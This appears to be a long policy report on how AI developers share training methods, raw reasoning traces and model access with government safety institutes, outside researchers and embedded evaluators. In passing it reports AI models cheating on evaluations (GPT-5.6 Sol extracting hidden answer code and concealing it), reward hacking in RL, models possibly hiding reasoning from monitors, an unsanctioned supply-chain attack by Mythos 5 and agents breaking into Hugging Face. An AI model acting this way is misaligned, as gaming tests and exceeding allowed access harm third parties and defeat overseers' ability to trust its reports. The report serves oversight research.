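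Existing agreements give institutes much more information about models and their safeguards than about training. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release and work with the companies on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies. NIST did not mention training methods in the announcement.

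In May 2026 the US body, CAISI, signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Experts from other parts of government could join the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

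CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as the 2024 ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement refers to "information-sharing", which could cover training methods, but the work it describes is testing models for national security risks.

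In September 2025, the companies described their work with both institutes and gave more detail about what they share. OpenAI let UK AISI test safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It provided "helpful-only" models with some guardrails removed, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and internal policy guidance. UK AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, the models that check for misuse. This helped testers find weaknesses in the monitors, but it could not show how OpenAI had trained GPT-5 or whether GPT-5's own reasoning was a reliable guide to its behaviour.

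Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also lists completely unprotected models, classifier scores, known vulnerabilities and details of Anthropic's safeguard architecture among what the company shared. "Architecture" here means the arrangement of the protective systems around a model, and in OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Agent it refers to the product. Neither use covers the design of the neural network, which safety researchers would need to know about in the case of recurrent depth.

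The 2025 work is a good argument for sharing methods. Anthropic found that detailed documents helped testers concentrate on likely weaknesses instead of "searching blindly". One of the testers' attacks led the company to rebuild its safeguard architecture. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits them to access to non-public tools and safeguard details. Testers who knew how a company had rewarded a model could likewise look for the kinds of reasoning those rewards might have suppressed.

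Google DeepMind (2025) made the broadest published promise when it announced a partnership with UK AISI in December 2025. The company said it would share "proprietary models, data and ideas", publish joint findings and work with the institute on monitoring chains of thought. An unpublished training method could count as a proprietary idea, but the promise is general, so the company can choose which ideas to share and when to share them.

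| Arrangement | What the institute receives | Are training methods included? |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | NIST names models and joint research, not methods |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before release, often with fewer safeguards | NIST mentions "information-sharing" but not methods |
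| OpenAI's work with UK AISI, 2025 | Models with fewer guardrails, safeguard prototypes, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI lists none |
| Anthropic's work with both institutes, 2025 | Unprotected models, classifiers, safeguard documents | Anthropic lists none |
| Google DeepMind's partnership with UK AISI, December 2025 | Proprietary models, data and ideas | Possibly, as "ideas" |

None of these accounts describes a company telling an institute about a new training method before releasing the model. A company may have done so in confidence during a technical discussion. Anthropic and OpenAI both had ample opportunity, since Anthropic gave the institutes access at various stages of model development and OpenAI's technical staff met UK AISI about once a week for several months.

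### Whether an institute could warn researchers

Suppose a company told an institute in March that its next model, due in July, would do much more of its reasoning outside text. The institute could design better tests, but academics wouldn't know about the change unless the institute warned them publicly or told selected researchers in private.

The institute could issue the warning without describing the design. It could announce that a forthcoming model had a much greater capacity for hidden reasoning, and list the kinds of monitoring results that researchers should recheck. It could even leave out the company's name, although with so few companies at the frontier, readers might guess it. Competitors would get a hint that the approach works, which is a real disadvantage to the company, but they would still have to develop the method themselves.

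The public announcements of the American agreements do not explain who decides whether an institute may issue such a warning. An agreement could settle this in advance by listing facts that the institute may always publish, such as the ratio of a model's opaque serial depth to that of an open model. Without such a list, the institute would have to negotiate each warning with a company that has a commercial reason to delay it.

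The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has continued to publish its own work. In October 2026 it released an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). It also published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. The investigation shows that the institute can report uncomfortable facts about a named company's model, but it concerns the model's behaviour, which is less commercially sensitive than an unpublished architecture.

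The American institute, CAISI, has lost much of its ability to warn anyone. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts thought this would probably end if security agencies gained more control.

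In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found in November that publication had not resumed. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

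The move towards security might make companies more willing to disclose their methods, because security agencies have long experience of protecting secrets and can test models in classified settings. But the move also makes the information less likely to reach the researchers who need it. Kolt and colleagues also warn that the intended recipients of a report might misuse it. A government that wants its own advanced AI could use an unpublished training method for purposes unrelated to safety.

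### Whether the staff could use the information

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs to be able to keep information secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent. The American institute, CAISI, has the expertise but is weaker on authority and independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, describes the institute's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Someone with that background should readily understand why a new reward or a looped architecture might matter.

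No one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos shortly before the government restricted the model's export in 2026, but the publication Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. If CAISI concluded that a new architecture made a model too hard to monitor, it could tell the company and other officials, but both could ignore the warning.

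The institute also has little money and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer had earlier reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director within days of his appointment. His successor stayed only a few months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in as acting director. Companies may hesitate to give the institute their most valuable secrets when they don't know who will run it next year.

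UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence about CAISI's ability, since some of its findings may be classified. For training methods, a stronger point in UK AISI's favour is its research with Google DeepMind on monitoring chains of thought, where its staff could directly use information about a new architecture.

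An institute can learn some things about a model without being told by the company. If it had access to the model and could switch off its written reasoning, it could run the tests Redwood Research suggests for measuring what a model can do without that reasoning. A much higher score than the previous model's would be a reason to ask whether the architecture had changed. Model access is therefore a partial check on a company's account of its architecture, but a poor check on its account of the rewards used in training.

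### When a company stays silent

A company that doesn't report a new method to an institute currently faces no obvious penalty. The deposit that Kolt and colleagues suggest would put some money at stake. A company might pay $10 million, for example, and get a quarter of it back after each year of full reporting. But the deposit would deter concealment only if someone could discover that a report was incomplete and if the sum were large compared with the commercial value of keeping a method secret.

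If governments made reporting compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would want legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved independent auditors to help detect it. They would also want companies protected from legal liability for what they disclosed, since fear of lawsuits could discourage reporting.

In September 2026 the British institute's access to the models themselves came into doubt. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. If UK AISI doesn't receive a model before release, it can't test it in time or look for signs of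 an undisclosed method.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in relying on companies' home governments, as the Seoul commitments do for sensitive information. OpenAI and Anthropic's home government is the United States, whose institute had stopped publishing. An American company could keep that part of its promise by giving everything to the US government, and UK AISI, which was still publishing, might receive nothing. The institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, but a company that trusts only one of them could ask it not to pass a training method to the other.

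Other American policies do not clearly fill the gap. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, so outsiders could not check whether it included questions about companies' training methods. In December the administration and six companies set dates for carrying out their voluntary accord on AI. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover internal controls, board committees and external auditors, but not reporting training methods to the government.

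OpenAI has offered its private assessors, including METR, access to source code and training data when an evaluation requires it, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is closer to disclosing training methods than anything OpenAI listed in its 2025 account of its work with the two government institutes.

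## Giving outside researchers the raw reasoning traces

Most safety researchers don't work for a government institute or have a contract with an AI company. They study the leading closed models, whose weights are secret, through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model), and they pay for reasoning they can't read. With the raw traces, they could look for signs of a new training method themselves instead of waiting for a company to announce one.

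### What a trace can reveal

A separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. A summary keeps the key ideas, which is enough for most users, but much of the evidence about training is in the original wording. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese after training that rewarded correct results regardless of how readable the reasoning was. A summary in tidy English would keep the mathematics but omit the language mixing, which is a clue to how the model was trained.

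Unusual vocabulary can also be a clue to how a model was trained. In the comments on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one reader proposed checking whether rare words were more common when training had scored the reasoning than when it had scored only outcomes. The cause of compressed text is harder to identify. Suppose one model writes "check whether the sum is even" and its successor writes "sum even? k go". A researcher might suspect that more RL had weakened the model's habit of writing as people do, or that the company had begun to penalize long reasoning. The researcher couldn't tell which from the traces alone, but would have a specific question to ask.

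Reasoning about graders reveals more about how a model was trained. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts lists, and the model writes in its reasoning that the hidden tests probably use only short lists. The user never mentioned tests, so the model probably learned to expect them in training, where a program graded its code. A summary might reduce this to "considering lists of different lengths", which leaves out the tests. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers report that their agents found more complex ways to cheat as RL continued, and that the only general remedy so far was for people to watch for it, which they doubted would scale. Giving outside researchers the raw traces would at least let more people look for cheating.

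A reasoning trace does not show whether training rewarded it. If a model's traces never mention graders, graders may play no part in its reasoning, or training may have taught it to leave them out. Anthropic could read all of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning but took a long time to notice that the reward code could read some of it too.

A trace also can't show how much reasoning happened in internal states, since a looped model and an ordinary one could write the same trace. Redwood Research's test without a chain of thought would partly measure this, but outsiders can run it only if the company lets them switch the reasoning off. OpenAI's API documentation page *Reasoning models* lists a setting that does this for GPT-5.5. Anthropic doesn't allow it for Claude Opus 5.5 or for its Fable and Mythos models, so outsiders can't run the test on the Claude models where it would matter most.

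OpenAI's API reports how many hidden reasoning tokens each response used. In one example from the documentation, they make up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. If a new model solved the same problems with a quarter as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor, it might be doing the missing steps inside the network, or it might just have stopped repeating itself. Someone who could compare the old and new traces would have a good chance of telling which.

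### Why companies hide traces

When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in September 2024, its main argument was that it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This meant it couldn't train the text to follow its policies, and it didn't want to show customers text that it hadn't trained in this way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, which it tried to reduce by showing a summary and teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answers.

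*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, explains that showing customers the full reasoning gives a company a motive to clean it up in training, which may teach the model to stop writing down its bad thoughts. DeepSeek's conduct fits this worry. It showed R1's full reasoning to all users, and it had trained that reasoning to keep to one language and look harmless. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it may have had other motives.

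This is a good argument for hiding traces from the public, but a much weaker one for hiding them from safety researchers, who prefer informative text even if it is ugly. It also assumes that the company doesn't reward or penalize the reasoning during training, which outsiders can't check without training records. OpenAI later found that some of its graders had seen reasoning by accident.

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of using it to create R1. Willison also objected that hiding how a model had evaluated a complex prompt was a big step backwards for people who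 build software on the model.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent unauthorized distillation, which it describes as industrial in scale and often involving thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as getting help with cyberattacks or weapons. It also notes that the reasoning can contain private information.

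Anthropic has reduced access to Claude's raw reasoning over time. It returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to API users. For the Claude 4 models it returned summaries, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full text "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. By November 2026 no display setting returned the raw text, and the newest models left out even the summary unless the user asked for it. Some of them may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. A researcher comparing the wording of Claude's reasoning across models would have had to stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet or ask the sales team for access to the full text from later models.

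Google also gives users of its Gemini API summaries of what it calls the model's raw thoughts.

The risk of distillation is a serious reason to withhold traces from anonymous accounts. But someone copying a model's abilities wants a large number of traces, while a researcher could learn a good deal about a change in training from a few hundred. A company could verify researchers' identities, limit how many traces each one receives and forbid them to train models on the text.

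### Programmes open to independent researchers

None of the main access programmes promises raw traces.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Raw traces | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI early access for safety testing, December 2024 | Safety and security researchers | Early access to OpenAI's next frontier models | No promise in the call | None in the call |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for 12 months | No | A separate sharing and publication policy |
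| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Usually $1,000 of API credits | No | None in the description |
| Google's Gemini Academic Program | Researchers at academic institutions in supported countries | API credits and higher rate limits | No, summaries only | None in the description |

OpenAI's early access had the best timing for studying a new training method, because researchers could start before the model's public release. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited them to build evaluations, such as tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals), and to demonstrate how advanced reasoning could cause serious harm. But OpenAI didn't offer to explain how it had trained the models, and applications closed on 10 January 2025.

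The longer-running Researcher Access Program covers only publicly available models. OpenAI hopes applicants will study, among other questions, whether they can "make inferences about the training procedure" from a model's inner workings. This is a good question, but the program's credits buy the same API access that any customer has, without weights or raw reasoning.

The schedule is also slow. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* estimates that successful applicants will wait another four to six weeks for their credits. A researcher who applied in April to study a model released that month would probably start in July or August, unless they paid for the first experiments themselves. Anthropic and Google review applications monthly.

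Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) rules out access to nonpublic models, which the company reserves for "a very limited number" of partners who test models before release. In special cases, researchers can apply separately for paid access to certain retired models. This could help them compare model generations, but they would see the reasoning only in the form the API still returns.

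Researchers on both companies' programmes must still follow the usual usage policies. An experiment designed to make a model plan sabotage can look like misuse, and a suspended account could end the project. OpenAI lets researchers appeal. At Anthropic, both exemptions and deeper access favour people the company already knows. Applicants to its internal exemption process must already be collaborating closely with an employee. Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, lists one case of much deeper access at Anthropic, where Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research received the same access as an employee.

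Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists safety evaluations as an area of interest, but it limits eligibility to people at academic institutions, which excludes independent nonprofits unless they count as academic research organizations. Google can also withdraw access at its discretion, which a researcher planning to publish something unflattering would have to consider.

OpenAI's largest offer to academics has a different purpose. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes free access through 2027 for researchers in science and mathematics, each of whom can invite four collaborators. This might help a chemist analyse results, but giving more people access does little for safety researchers if everyone sees the same summaries of the model's reasoning.

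### Structured and graduated access

The idea of giving researchers special access is older than hidden reasoning. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access their work required. Under structured access, a company keeps control of the model but lets outsiders do more with it than ordinary customers can, through a system designed to prevent them from misusing or copying it. Bucknall and Trager sorted the possible permissions into five groups:

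- sampling, which means sending prompts and receiving output, sometimes with the probability of each token;
- fine-tuning, or training the model further;
- inspecting its internal numbers;
- modifying those numbers;
- receiving background information, such as training data, saved copies from different stages of training, and details of the architecture and training procedure.

They found that researchers had dropped some projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models. Basic sampling was enough for many evaluations, but researchers who observed something interesting often couldn't explain it because they didn't know enough about the model's architecture or training. Raw traces alone would not have solved this problem. They can show that a model's wording has changed, but a researcher still needs some information about the training to work out why.

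When Bucknall and Trager wrote, a year before o1, models that reasoned in text normally did so in their visible output, so anyone who could sample from a model could read its reasoning. When companies hid the reasoning, they removed it from the most basic level of access.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" for sufficiently trusted researchers on sufficiently relevant projects. The APIs would let users fine-tune models, see token probabilities and keep working with older versions after the company had replaced them. They would also provide more information about training, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as the amount of fine-tuning.

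Comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training would be especially useful for detecting a new training method. A company could let a researcher give the same 500 problems to three copies, saved before RL, halfway through and at the end. If the English in the reasoning traces became harder to follow only in the last copy, the researcher would know that the change occurred in the second half of RL. If the model discussed graders halfway through but had stopped by the end, the researcher could ask the company whether its rewards had caused the change. The researcher wouldn't need to see the training code, and competitors would learn very little.

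Asimov's Addendum proposed giving different types of users different levels of access to traces. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and regulators of high-risk systems could audit how those systems reached their decisions. Everyone else could still get summaries. The essay points out that nobody outside the companies had tools to check whether the summaries were faithful, and a researcher with both the traces and the summaries could start checking.

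Giving businesses access is the riskiest part, because a company trying to copy a model could pose as a customer with a critical application. Researchers are fewer and easier to vet, but if the AI company alone decides who qualifies, it can favour people who are unlikely to criticize it. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead, with the company allowed to object on specified grounds, such as a link to a competitor.

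In a 2026 workshop paper on monitorability, Davies and Guest asked companies to give qualified third parties access to the chain of thought. Companies already do this for a few organizations. METR, for example, read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company would need to settle publication terms before giving academics the same access, because a researcher who can't quote the traces can't show readers the evidence for a claim about odd vocabulary. Short excerpts, checked for private information, would help competitors very little. But they might embarrass the company and put it under some pressure to clean up the reasoning, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

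### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who can't get traces from a closed model can study an open-weight one. They can run it on their own machines, read everything it writes, train it further and change its internals. The Future of Life Institute's comparison listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as companies that had released the weights of their frontier models by July 2025. OpenAI has released open-weight reasoning models too. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that run these models to include the raw reasoning in responses by default, although OpenAI doesn't provide raw reasoning from the models it hosts itself.

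Open models are best for testing methods of investigation, because researchers can create the problem they want to detect. They could make two copies of a model, reward one for never mentioning graders and train the other on outcomes alone, then test whether a colleague could tell the copies apart from the traces alone. If the colleague failed, there would be little reason to trust the same method on a closed model. Even a method that worked would still need a test on the closed model, whose training might have left different signs.

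Findings about how often something happens carry over much less well. Researchers might find that an open model discusses graders in 5% of its traces, but that figure depends on the model's rewards, and a closed model with different rewards might do it far more often or never. R1 is a useful subject partly because DeepSeek published which rewards it used. Researchers usually don't know whether the company behind a closed model used similar ones.

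Architecture also limits the comparison. Ouro let researchers vary the number of loops and see how monitorability changed, but its models are tiny and gave mixed results across tasks. Although OpenAI made both gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra, Astra's reported recurrent depth is a reason to doubt that findings about one apply to the other. OpenAI could help by stating how the two differ in opaque serial depth and in whether any grader read their reasoning. Researchers would then know which gpt-oss results they could reasonably expect to hold for Astra and which they would have to test again.

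## Disclosure to evaluators under contract or inside the company

Under a confidentiality agreement, an evaluator learns something about how a company trained a model, uses that information to choose tests and interpret the results, and publishes only a conclusion. For example, OpenAI could tell an outside evaluator how GPT-6 Astra differs from gpt-oss without telling anyone else.

Suppose an evaluator asks whether any grader read a model's reasoning during training, and the company answers that one did in 2% of attempts, all of them office tasks. The evaluator can then give less weight to innocent-looking reasoning about office work and look for misbehaviour there in other ways. In its public report, the evaluator might write only that the model's reasoning is weaker evidence on some tasks than on others. This gives readers a conclusion that accounts for the flaw in training without revealing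 anything about the rewards to competitors.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessment as an extra protection against self-confirmation. An evaluator can provide that protection only if it knows enough about the model to disagree with the company.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. It examined whether the model, or a slightly improved successor, could pose certain severe risks, but did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). METR thought that developers should ideally do this kind of evaluation before or during training and adapt it to their training plans. Information about the training method could still change how METR interpreted its results, but it came too late to change how OpenAI trained the model.

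METR asked OpenAI to complete a new "assurance checklist" because METR's own tests of GPT-5 could have been misleading in two ways. The capability scores would be too low if the model could do more than it showed, and the monitoring results would look too good if training had taught it to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. METR said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that neither problem had misled it. OpenAI's assurance that it had put no "direct" pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning would support that confidence.

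The exact questions and answers are not public. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organization had redacted from its report: details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but it doesn't let readers judge how informative the answers were. If an evaluator asks a company whether its model can do long reasoning outside text, "no" is a much stronger answer than "not to our knowledge". Because the specific language is redacted, readers can't tell which kind of answer METR received, or how much of its confidence came from the answers rather than its own tests.

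Researchers without a contract had much less information, because OpenAI described the training only in general terms in its system card for GPT-5, as it later did for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

By the time METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had replaced the checklist with a questionnaire originally written for its pilot Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims for the new model. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning through an API and test a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards.

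Updated answers are more useful than a single set because the evaluator can compare them with the earlier ones. If a company's answer about graders changed from "none read the reasoning" to "some do", METR would know which earlier findings to recheck. METR did not include the answers in its account of the evaluation, so other researchers can't compare them.

The results show how much an evaluator may need private information. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

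| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can check the trend, but not any scores that only METR received.

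METR also used a fact about training to interpret the model's misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed what it had done, but it did both fairly openly, and METR took this openness as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. One reason was that OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought. If OpenAI had penalized models for writing about power but not for writing about cheating, open cheating would provide very little evidence about whether the model had a hidden tendency to seek power.

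METR's conclusion depends heavily on that answer being right, and OpenAI had already accidentally exposed the reasoning of earlier models to graders. METR also wrote that if future models misbehaved less visibly, no traditional evaluation before release could determine whether they had improved or had learned to evade the monitors. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

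### OpenAI's right to approve the text

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. The two organizations informally understood that this review was to check for confidential material and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR reports that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and that it may freely publish any part that depends only on information that is now public.

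But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considered the arrangement an excellent step and thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

This right matters more for training methods than for test results. If METR catches a released model cheating, it can usually show the public how to reproduce the test. But if METR learns from a confidential answer that a new architecture has made the model's reasoning a poor guide to its behaviour, the conclusion depends on that answer, and the company can stop METR from publishing it. The informal understanding makes this less likely, but the company has the most reason to abandon it when the conclusion is bad.

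### The pledges of September 2026

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to move inside the companies. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

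On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside the leading companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who works on training can read the code that computes rewards, look up old experiments and ask a colleague why the model runs some of its layers twice. Taken literally, Altman's promise would cover most of what safety researchers need to know about a new method.

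OpenAI soon published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including that the company should have time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay suits a security flaw, but it could leave outside researchers relying on results that a new architecture has made invalid. Confidential reports to government institutes carry the same risk.

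Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposed organizing the work around specific safety claims that the developer would make and the evaluator would try to verify or disprove.

Evaluators have found that lack of time can limit them as much as lack of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its internal records. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered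 much worse than that of human researchers. An evaluator with only a few days to study an unfamiliar training method would probably also have to decide whether to delegate analysis to AI agents.

### What the November contracts allow

On 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors. It announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

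| Assessor | Task | Material it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code and datasets, RL results with rewards and available reasoning, intermediate versions of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and later the strength of its monitors | Intermediate versions, recorded attempts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
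| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

Apollo has the most explicit access to training methods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers will see the rewards from RL runs. According to OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, they will also see records of "training intervention".

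If Apollo could see the reward for each attempt alongside the model's reasoning, it could test a company's account of its training. For example, it might collect 1,000 pairs of attempts with equally good answers, where the model's reasoning mentioned the grader in only one attempt in each pair. If the attempts that mentioned the grader earned consistently lower rewards, the scoring probably depended partly on the reasoning, even if the company had said otherwise. METR had no such check when it accepted OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.

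Apollo may find architecture harder to investigate. Its access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. But details of a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning would be both unfavourable and valuable intellectual property, so Apollo couldn't easily tell why OpenAI had withheld them. Apollo could still measure what the intermediate models can do without written reasoning, and ask OpenAI to explain any sudden improvement.

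Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge and say which questions it couldn't assess. These terms are better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion that depended on private information. OpenAI can still have evidence removed, but readers should at least be told when this happens.

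Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The access it lists includes raw reasoning but not reward code or architecture details. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more, and will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member.

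Transluce has editorial control over its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it will examine at least one such model. This is a serious restriction for training methods, because a company usually tries a new method in an internal model first. If Transluce found that such a model's reasoning had become misleading, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But outside researchers would not hear about it until OpenAI released a model with the same problem.

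METR may set its own priorities within the selected RL run. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR wrote in that October proposal that evaluators running independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including the training code. OpenAI's published description of METR's access doesn't mention training code, although IT Pro quotes a general statement that assessors may receive source code when an evaluation requires it.

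Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

### The argument over access

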